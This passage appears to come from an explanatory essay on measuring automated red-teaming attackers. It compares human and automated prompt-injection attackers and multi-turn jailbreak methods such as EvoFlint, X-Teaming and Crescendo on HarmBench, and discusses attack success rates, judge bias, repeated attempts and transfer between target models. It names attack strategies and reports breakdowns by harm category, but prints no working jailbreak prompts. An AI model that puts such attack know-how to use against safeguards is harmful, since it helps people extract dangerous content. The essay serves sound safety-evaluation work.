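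People who did not write the annotations should grade the test conversations in random order, without knowing which version produced them. Graders might still recognise human-informed attacks by their style, such as a realistic story about a family emergency, so they should also record which version they think produced each conversation. If their guesses are no better than chance, the blinding worked.

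As a check, a fixed automatic judge can score the same conversations. If the judge disagrees with people more on one version than on another, that version may have learned to exploit the judge.

Such a test needs far more than 11 conversations per category. Detecting a rise from 72% to 79% at the usual 5% significance and 80% power would take about 590 conversations per version. Four versions would need about 2,360, and grading them at ten minutes each would take a person nearly 400 hours. The studio could halve the grading time by having people grade only the automatic and human versions and leaving the others to the judge.

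Each version should go through the whole learning process several times, with different annotated conversations each time. After only one round of learning, even a long test could be misleading, because one unusually good or bad lesson could affect all 590 conversations.

Running the same number of conversations with and without human lessons doesn't account for the cost of annotation. If the price of 150 annotations would pay for 500 more automated conversations, the studio should also test an automatic version that receives those 500, because human lessons could improve results for the same number of conversations but still be a worse use of the same money.

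### People and machines as rival attackers

In other studies, people write the attacks themselves instead of commenting on a machine's. These studies show how good people are at writing attacks, which is relevant to how much they could teach an automated attacker, but the studies do not measure the effect of feedback.

In a blog post, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of prompt-injection scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios came from a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The contest's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and competed for $40,000 in prizes. OpenAI ran GPT-Red on a replica of the contest's platform.

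The 13% human figure may be an average over individual attacks, some of which people may have written for other models. Wallace and colleagues say in the accompanying paper that the comparison uses average ASR. The figure is probably not the share of scenarios that people broke, because at least one person succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%) on Claude Opus 4.5, the contest's most resistant model, and Dziemian and colleagues found no lower share on any other model. If the 13% is an average over attacks, the comparison sets typical human attacks against the best one that GPT-Red could find for each scenario.

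GPT-Red's lead over people also has more than one source. GPT-5.5, which has no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red is not always better than people, who may find kinds of attack that it would not try.

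In an earlier study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), people outperformed an evolutionary search on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. Participants in an online contest collectively succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. The search was similar to EvoFlint's. It used MAP-Elites to keep varied prompts, a language model to rewrite them and another model to score the results from 1 to 10.

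The difference between the search and an individual was much smaller. Only three people tried every scenario. The best succeeded in 75% of scenarios, about two more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The counting method could explain much of the reversal. If 20 people each had an independent 13% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 94% of the time.

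*IH-Challenge* reports a similar gap for paid testers, who succeeded against GPT-5-Mini in 36.2% of tasks but only 1.5% of attempts, with an average of 33 attempts per task.

The studies also differ in other ways that affect the result.

| | GPT-Red against people | Evolutionary search against people |
|---|---|---|
| Target | GPT-5.1 | Several models, with various defences |
| Human success | Probably an average over attacks | At least one person succeeds |
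| Human incentives | Shares of a $40,000 prize fund | $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, and up to $8,000 for the top scorers |
| Human effort | About 585 attempts per person, over many models and scenarios | Usually fewer than 500 people per scenario, with unequal effort |
| Machine effort | Repeated tests of drafts on the target | One search of up to 800 queries per scenario |
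| Attacker's training | Reinforcement learning on a very large scale | None specific to attacking |

The incentives did not always reward the outcome the researchers later compared. The contest behind the 2025 study gave more points for shorter successful prompts, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep shortening their attacks. This could lower their success rate per attempt without changing the number of scenarios they broke.

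In the later contest, participants could switch to another model or scenario when they got stuck, but GPT-Red had to attack GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was also added to the contest late and received fewer attempts than the other models. The contest hid the models' names, so participants could not easily use what they knew about a particular company's models, while GPT-Red had trained against a range of OpenAI's models.

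More effort could also have changed the 2025 result. Nasr and colleagues note that their search varied greatly from run to run and would probably have benefited from several independent attempts, which the human group in effect had. But most of the search's progress came in the first 100 to 200 queries, so extending a single run might have added little.

Automated attackers have also improved since 2025, which probably explains part of GPT-Red's result. The two studies cannot show how much, because they used different attackers, targets and counting methods.

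### Conversation and the value of human ideas

Flint and EvoFlint attack through conversation, but in both comparisons the attacker planted text for an AI agent to read instead of conversing with it. MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is not good at attacks that involve back-and-forth conversation, and that people would have few problems with them. If this is right, human feedback could help more in conversational attacks than the 84% and 13% suggest.

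The article reports no test of this weakness. Wallace and colleagues mention only the smaller amount of multi-turn training, which they plan to increase. The weakness may therefore disappear with more training, and it may not apply to EvoFlint, which is built for conversation.

The cases where people succeed and the machine fails matter more than the overall winner to a developer deciding whether to buy feedback. In the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, this happened in about nine of 29 scenarios. The human attacks on those nine would have given the search something it had not found in 800 queries, although a second run might have found some of it too. The figures for GPT-Red do not show whether people broke any of the 16% of scenarios in which GPT-Red failed.

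The film studio could count these cases before commissioning any annotations. Suppose its attacker gets the endings of 14 out of 20 films, and a few hired testers get eight. If the attacker also got all eight, the testers' feedback may add little. If it missed three of them, the testers' conversations about those three films are the best ones to annotate. The studio can then check whether the annotations help the attacker with films that neither it nor the testers have tried.

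## Comparing attackers across a portfolio of target models

An attacker that does well against one model may do badly against another, so researchers compare attackers on a portfolio of targets. Qiao and colleagues ran EvoFlint and six published methods against four models, using the 159 HarmBench behaviours. The table shows the percentage of behaviours that each method elicited.

| Method | Format | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen | Mean |
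|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | Single prompt | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Flip | Single prompt | 62.9 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| TAP | Single prompt | 51.6 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 19.5 | 20.8 |
| ActorAttack | Conversation | 57.2 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 19.5 | 26.9 |
| Crescendo | Conversation | 53.5 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 41.5 | 29.9 |
| X-Teaming | Conversation | 62.3 | 20.2 | 17.4 | 76.1 | 44.0 |
| EvoFlint | Conversation | 98.7 | 35.8 | 59.7 | 94.3 | 72.1 |

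EvoFlint came first on every target. On GPT-4o, Flip broke 100 behaviours and X-Teaming broke 99, although Qiao and colleagues write that X-Teaming came second on every target.

EvoFlint's mean score across the targets was more than 28 points above that of X-Teaming, the next-best attacker. The paper also claims a lead of that size over every rival on every target, but EvoFlint led X-Teaming by only 15.6 points on Claude and 18.2 on Qwen, compared with 36.4 on GPT-4o and 42.3 on GPT-5.4.

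A related claim, that the gap is widest on the hardest targets, depends on how the gap is measured. In percentage points, it was smallest on Claude, the hardest target. As a ratio, EvoFlint broke 3.4 times as many behaviours as X-Teaming on GPT-5.4, 1.8 times as many on Claude, 1.6 on GPT-4o and 1.2 on Qwen. But the ratio can't be large on easy targets. X-Teaming broke 76.1% of the behaviours on Qwen, so even a perfect attacker would have reached a ratio of only 1.3.

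### Results by risk category

EvoFlint broke at least 96% of behaviours in every risk category on GPT-4o, but its success varied widely by category on the two harder models, Claude and GPT-5.4. On Claude, it broke 91% of behaviours involving cybercrime, 9% of those involving illegal activity and none involving chemical and biological weapons. On GPT-5.4, it broke 88% for cybercrime, 85% for misinformation, 47% for chemical and biological weapons and 36% for illegal activity.

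GPT-5.4 and Claude show similar patterns across these three categories, although Qiao and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as inverting Claude's pattern. Both models were most vulnerable in cybercrime and held up better in the other two categories. The main difference is that Claude held up much better in those two than GPT-5.4 did.

The breakdown is more useful to a safety team than the overall rate of 35.8%, which isn't representative of any of these three categories on Claude. But the categories average only about 26 behaviours each, so an attacker that fails on all 26 could still have a true success rate as high as 11% on behaviours of that kind.

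### Unfinished runs and two versions of Qwen

X-Teaming had finished 94 of the 159 behaviours on Claude when Qiao and colleagues stopped the evaluation. It had succeeded on 19 of those 94, or 20.2%. Its success rate on all 159 could have been anywhere from 12%, if it had failed on the remaining 65, to 53%, if it had succeeded on all of them.

To match EvoFlint's 57 successes, X-Teaming would have had to succeed on 38 of the remaining 65 behaviours, nearly three times its success rate up to that point. That is unlikely if the 94 behaviours it tested were a random selection. It is less unlikely if the run took the categories in order and had not yet reached cybercrime, where Claude was weakest. Qiao and colleagues could settle this by reporting EvoFlint's success rate on the same 94 behaviours. X-Teaming's run on GPT-5.4 also stopped early, but it left only four behaviours untested, so its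 full score must lie between 17.0% and 19.5%.

The Qwen column combines results from two models. EvoFlint and X-Teaming attacked Qwen3-32B, while the other five methods attacked Qwen3.5-27B, the default in their published code. Without that column, EvoFlint has the highest mean at 64.7%, followed by X-Teaming at 33.3%, ActorAttack at 29.4% and Crescendo at 26.0%.

EvoFlint's lead is slightly larger on these three targets, so it does not depend on the mismatch. X-Teaming's advantage over ActorAttack, however, falls from 17 points to 4. X-Teaming had looked like by far the strongest rival mainly because of a target that ActorAttack was not tested on.

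### How many conversations each score took

Qiao and colleagues ran each rival with the settings from its published code, so they did not equalise the budgets. EvoFlint's search used about 1,350 conversations with each target, or 8.5 per listed behaviour, not counting any trials of the seed plans.

In the final test, EvoFlint applied the archived strategies for each risk category to the behaviours in that category, but Qiao and colleagues do not say how many strategies they tried on each behaviour. If they tried all of them, the test added between 4 and 10 conversations per behaviour on GPT-4o.

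Extra tries raise the ASR per behaviour most when each try has a small but not negligible chance of success. The table is based on the assumption that the tries are independent.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 20 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | 100% |

An attacker that succeeds 5% of the time would score 64% if it had 20 independent tries and needed only one success, while one that succeeds 20% of the time would score 20% with a single try. Comparing only these scores would make the worse attacker look better.

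The figures in the table are also correct only if every behaviour is equally hard. Suppose the film studio's old chatbot always reveals the endings of two films out of ten and never reveals the other eight, while its new chatbot reveals each ending one time in five. Both have an ASR of 20% per attempt. After 20 attempts on each film, the ASR is still 20% for the old chatbot but 99% for the new one.

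*Comparison requires valid measurement* varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, in two Llama 2 models. A single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time on average, except at the highest temperatures. But higher temperatures gave more prompts at least a small chance of success, so a larger share of prompts succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

The same paper criticises an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG, because the new attack had 392 attempts at each prompt and GCG had one. In the paper's own test, 160 unaltered prompts were sent to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. Most of the elaborate attacks in a previous comparison had scored below 60% on that model, though with a different judge. Anyone who reports a best-of-many success rate should therefore also report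 the success rate from repeating the unaltered prompt.

Repeated attempts also make a large difference on newer models. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) trained a multi-turn attacker that decides for itself when to end a conversation. The attacker succeeded against GPT-5.4 on 53.5% of the 159 HarmBench behaviours in one attempt and 91.8% within ten. If the behaviours were all equally hard and the attempts independent, ten attempts would have succeeded on more than 99.9%.

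A fairer comparison would give X-Teaming as many extra conversations as EvoFlint used in its search. X-Teaming broke 17.4% of behaviours on GPT-5.4 in one run, and nine independent runs would raise that to 82%, well above EvoFlint's 59.7%. The real gain would be smaller, because X-Teaming already tries several plans in a run and would keep failing on the hardest behaviours. Qiao and colleagues did not measure this gain, so we cannot tell from their results how much of EvoFlint's success comes from evolution and how much from making more attempts.

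In *Learning to Coordinate*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same limit of 8 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, counting everything the attacker, the target and the judge read or wrote. They separately reported the resources used to develop each method.

Counting development tokens can change which method uses fewer tokens overall. L2C used 12.4 billion tokens in development, compared with 6.8 billion for AutoRedTeamer. Against Llama-3.1-70B, L2C then used half a million fewer tokens per attempt than AutoRedTeamer. It would need 11,200 attempts to make up the difference, and the test had 477. EvoFlint's search also requires upfront computation, which is worthwhile only if the tester uses the archive often enough before the target changes.

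### Whether the search had already seen the test

Qiao and colleagues do not say which behaviours EvoFlint used during its search. If it used the same 159 as the final test, some strategies may have entered the archive because they suited particular behaviours in that test.

In the film example, the studio might evolve strategies on ten films and keep a strategy about stunt work because it revealed the ending of the only heist film. If the studio then tests the archive on the same ten films, that strategy succeeds again, but the result shows little about the studio's other films.

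Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A studio that wants to find as many leaks as possible on ten particular films can reasonably search and test on the same ten. But Qiao and colleagues attribute EvoFlint's lead to strategies that carry over between behaviours, and testing that claim requires behaviours the search has not used.

Two of the newer studies keep development and test requests separate. Xing and colleagues developed L2C on requests from another collection and removed any that overlapped with HarmBench. Feng and colleagues trained their attacker on 80% of AdvBench, an older list of harmful requests, and used HarmBench only for testing. Across five targets, the attacker averaged 82.6% on AdvBench and 82.2% on HarmBench, while an earlier version that wrote all its messages in advance fell from 74.5% to 67.4%. This suggests the new attacker generalises better to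 unfamiliar behaviours, but Feng and colleagues used a different judge for each list, which may explain some of the difference.

### The same methods in different papers

Qiao et al. and Feng et al. tested four of the same methods on GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 with the same number of HarmBench behaviours, but their results differ widely.

| Method | GPT-4o, Qiao | GPT-4o, Feng | GPT-5.4, Qiao | GPT-5.4, Feng |
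|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 62.9% | 35.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| ActorAttack | 57.2% | 9.0% | 16.4% | 1.3% |
| Crescendo | 53.5% | 43.4% | 13.2% | 9.4% |
| X-Teaming | 62.3% | 52.8% | 17.4% | 5.0% |

The papers used different judges, and Feng and colleagues allowed a single attempt and scored only the last reply in each conversation. Scoring only the last reply greatly lowers the measured success rate of some methods. GOAT's success rate on GPT-4o was 17.6% under this rule and 64.2% when Feng and colleagues counted a success in any of the first ten turns. For their own attacker, which tries to stop as soon as it succeeds, the figures were 80.5% and 87.4%.

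In the test by Xing and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on 59.0% of behaviours on GPT-5.4, almost the same as EvoFlint's 59.7%, even though EvoFlint's paper treats PAIR as an early single-prompt method. TAP, an extension of PAIR, succeeded on only 8.8% in the test by Qiao and colleagues.

PAIR's 59.0% needs some caution because it should be a share of 477 attempts (159 behaviours, three times each), but 281 successes would give 58.9% and 282 would give 59.1%. Several other percentages in the same table have this problem. Still, only a very large error could explain the gap between PAIR's result and TAP's 8.8%, so the set-up probably matters a great deal. PAIR had up to 8 million tokens per attempt, a different attacker model and a different judge.

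*Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which rules out comparing a rate from one attempt with a rate from 392. The rates must also measure those quantities accurately.

A judge can break the second condition even if its overall accuracy is the same on both targets. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On model A it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so it reports an ASR of 46%. On model B it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. Model A looks safer only because the judge's error rates differ between the two models. The paper therefore recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target and, where relevant, each attack method.

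### EvoFlint and GOAT with human labels

Reinforce Labs, where Qiao and colleagues work, ran a human-labelled comparison of EvoFlint and GOAT. It used one unnamed target and 20 conversations per policy for each attacker. The last column gives the result of Fisher's exact test.

| Policy | EvoFlint | GOAT | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | 80% | 25% | 0.001 |
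| Self-harm | 55% | 25% | 0.11 |

The gap on weapons is unlikely to be due to chance. Using human labels also avoids the possibility that EvoFlint's results came from learning to exploit its usual judge.

But the two attackers had different goals. Reinforce Labs ran GOAT through promptfoo, a testing tool with its own categories of harm. The company chose the categories closest to its own policies, but acknowledges that they do not match one to one. In the film example, this is like asking one attacker for the endings of old films and the other for the endings of films still in cinemas. The attacker with the old films would have an advantage even if the same people labelled all the conversations by the same standard.

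Giving both attackers the same written goals would fix this. Reinforce Labs could also name the target, since EvoFlint's 80% for weapons is very different from its 0% for chemical and biological weapons on Claude.

### Centific's Flint benchmark

Centific has published results for Flint on a larger portfolio. Its benchmark covers 11 text models from seven companies and scores each one, listing the most robust first. It also includes the average ASR across attack methods for four of the models.

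| Target | Score | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.1% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60.5% | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 42.8% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.1% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 41.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.6% | – |
| Kimi K2 | 37.3% | – |
| Grok 4 | 36.4% | 45.8% |
| Grok 4 Non-Reasoning | 35.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 24.1% | 59.9% |

Centific doesn't define the score, but it is not simply the share of attacks a model resisted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted about 91% of attacks but scored 68.1%. The two versions of Grok 4 have almost the same score, although their ASRs differ by more than ten points.

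The four attack methods were Flint, Crescendo, Opposite Day and Acronym. Flint had the highest average attack success rate, 68.6%, followed by Crescendo at 54.5%. If each method had a quarter of the 1,406 conversations, a rough 95% confidence interval for Flint's lead runs from 7 to 21 percentage points. Centific does not say whether the methods had equal budgets, whether Flint had earlier practice runs against these targets, or who judged the conversations.

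Labeling errors also affect the page's conclusion that open-weight models had much weaker safeguards than proprietary ones. Its table mislabels Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview as open-weight, and Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 Next 80B as proprietary. The table also lists two audio models at the bottom, although the benchmark is for text. The ranking of Flint above Crescendo is plausible, but the page has too many errors for a buyer to rely on small differences between models.

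### Choosing and describing the targets

The system prompt and the software around a model affect how a target responds, so a tester should record both along with the exact model version, not just the model's name.

Zhang and colleagues tested RedEvoAgent on three models, each running in Claude Code and in Codex. They also sent the original harmful requests without any attack. On Agent Security Bench, MiniMax-M2.5 carried out 72.5% of these requests in Claude Code and 63.2% in Codex, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out 83.9% in Claude Code and 97.1% in Codex. The measured gap between the two models therefore depends on where they run, at 11 points in Claude Code and 34 in Codex.

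The unaltered requests are also a useful baseline. RedEvoAgent succeeded in 100% of cases on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex, but that is only 2.9 percentage points higher than the success rate of the unaltered requests.

A high success rate without an attack can also suggest that the test list is poor. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examined a published list of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Models had complied with 31 to 52% of them unaltered, but of the ten about political activities, only one clearly broke the policy it was meant to test. For the film studio, the equivalent would be counting an answer to "Who directed this film?" as a leak.

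Easy targets also distort the mean. If Qiao and colleagues had added a fifth model that every method broke completely, EvoFlint's mean would have risen from 72.1% to 77.7%, and its lead over X-Teaming would have fallen from 28.1 to 22.5 points. On Claude and GPT-5.4 alone, EvoFlint averages 47.8% and X-Teaming averages 18.8%.

A lenient definition of success can make every target look easy. *AMT-X* (2026), which tests a multi-turn attacker whose plans are divided into phases, reports success rates of 97.6 to 100% under a lenient standard. The rates were 19 to 33 percentage points lower under a strict standard, which requires complete and usable detail. A portfolio should include some targets on which the attackers fail fairly often, because only those targets can show differences between good attackers.

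### Why two models with the same average can differ

Targets with similar average attack success rates can also have opposite weaknesses. Jain and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another and themselves in 21 scenarios. Attacks on Opus succeeded in 7.9% of 315 contests and attacks on GPT-5.4 in 9.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.57).

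Gemini had the highest overall rate of giving way, at 16.8%, but the ranking of the three models depended on the scenario. In repeated runs of a scenario about protecting a secret, Opus gave way in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in only 3. In another scenario, in which the attacker invents an authority, Gemini gave way in 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. On this evidence, a company whose chatbot holds customers' passwords should prefer Gemini to Opus.

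### Confidence intervals for paired results

Two attackers usually attempt the same behaviours, so we can compare them more precisely than if each had attempted a separate sample. Suppose attacker A gets the endings of 60 out of 100 films and attacker B gets 50. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Both succeed | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both fail | 95% interval for A's lead |
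|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same films | 45 | 15 | 5 | 35 | 1 to 19 points |
| Mostly different films | 25 | 35 | 25 | 15 | −5 to 25 points |

Only the films on which the attackers differ provide information about which is better. If *b* is the number that only A got, *c* the number that only B got and *n* the total, A's lead is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

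The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. With several attempts per film, the tester can instead use a bootstrap, which draws many random samples of films and recalculates the lead each time. Xing and colleagues describe a bootstrap with 10,000 samples that keeps all the results for one behaviour together, but their tables include no intervals.

Qiao and colleagues do not report which behaviours each method broke, so a reader can only treat the two methods' results as separate samples. The rough 95% intervals for EvoFlint's lead over X-Teaming are then 29 to 44 points on GPT-4o, 33 to 52 on GPT-5.4 and 11 to 26 on Qwen. On Claude the interval is 5 to 27, if the 94 behaviours that X-Teaming finished are representative. EvoFlint's lead is therefore probably not due to chance in which behaviours are on the list.

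These intervals don't account for how much the result would change if Qiao and colleagues ran the whole search again. In *AMT-X*, three runs of the same system differed by up to 12 points under the strict standard. That system made only 42 attacks per run, so EvoFlint's results may be steadier, but its search can still take a different course each time. Three complete searches per target would give a much better idea of the uncertainty than one.

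### Whether attacks carry over to other models

An archive is more valuable if it also works on models that were not used in the search. EvoFlint ran a separate search for each of its four targets. Qiao and colleagues do not report, for example, how well the archive from the GPT-4o search works against Claude.

Gautam and colleagues ran two AutoRISE searches, one on moderately robust targets and one on hard targets, and turned each into a fixed set of 200 prompts. They then sent both sets to 11 models, five of which had not been used in either search.

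| Target outside both searches | Prompts from moderate targets | Prompts from hard targets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Mean | 40.0% | 35.7% |

The prompts from the moderate targets have the higher mean, but they did better on only two of the five models. Much of their advantage comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to one of the targets in that search. Without GPT-4.1-mini, their mean is 28.0%, compared with 33.8% for the prompts from the hard targets. Gautam and colleagues suggest that hard targets force the search to find weaknesses that many models share. This explanation is reasonable, but it is based on a comparison of only two searches.

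They also found that individual attacks are unreliable. When they sent successful prompts again, the prompts worked only about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. The overall success rates were stable, with a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points between runs. A safety team therefore can't conclude that it has fixed a weakness just because one stored attack no longer works.

AutoRISE's portfolio is better suited than RedEvoAgent's to measuring transfer between models, because RedEvoAgent reused a skill only on the same target model. Its test instead measures whether a team that moves the same model to another coding program has to repeat the search.

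Attackers trained against one model may not transfer to the most robust models. Feng and colleagues trained their attacker against Llama-3.1-8B alone, and it succeeded on 80.5% of behaviours against GPT-4o and 66.7% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They found such attackers ineffective against GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra and two other hard targets, and trained a new attacker against each of these models.

A tester could measure how well EvoFlint's attacks transfer between models by running each of its four archives on all four targets. If the Claude archive did nearly as well on GPT-5.4 as GPT-5.4's own archive, the tester could skip a new search when testing the next model. The extra cost should be modest. Gautam and colleagues spent $116 on their two searches but only $1 to $3 on testing each additional model. Their attacks are single messages, though, and conversations would cost more.

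### Results on newer models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after EvoFlint's test on GPT-5.4. Feng and colleagues tested Astra on the same 159 behaviours, with one attempt each. X-Teaming succeeded on 6.3% of the behaviours and Crescendo on 3.8%. Their own attacker succeeded on 38.4% after training against Astra, compared with 53.5% on GPT-5.4 after training against that model.

Training against the target did not help every attacker. Feng and colleagues trained TRACE, another multi-turn attacker that uses reinforcement learning, against each model in turn. Its success rate was 39.0% against GPT-5.4 but only 3.8% against Astra. Astra therefore seems harder to attack, but one attacker's low score may only mean that the attacker failed to learn.

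A newer model can be easier to break. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attack as successful when at least four of five judges agreed. Automated attacks produced 1,315 harmful replies from Claude Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from the later Fable 5.1. The test on Fable 5.1 used half as many types of attack, so if each type had the same number of attempts, Fable 5.1 produced harmful replies about four times as often per attempt as Fable 5.

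The study also found that the changes between versions varied by type of harm. So if the film studio updates its chatbot's model, it should retest every category, including those in which the old version never failed.
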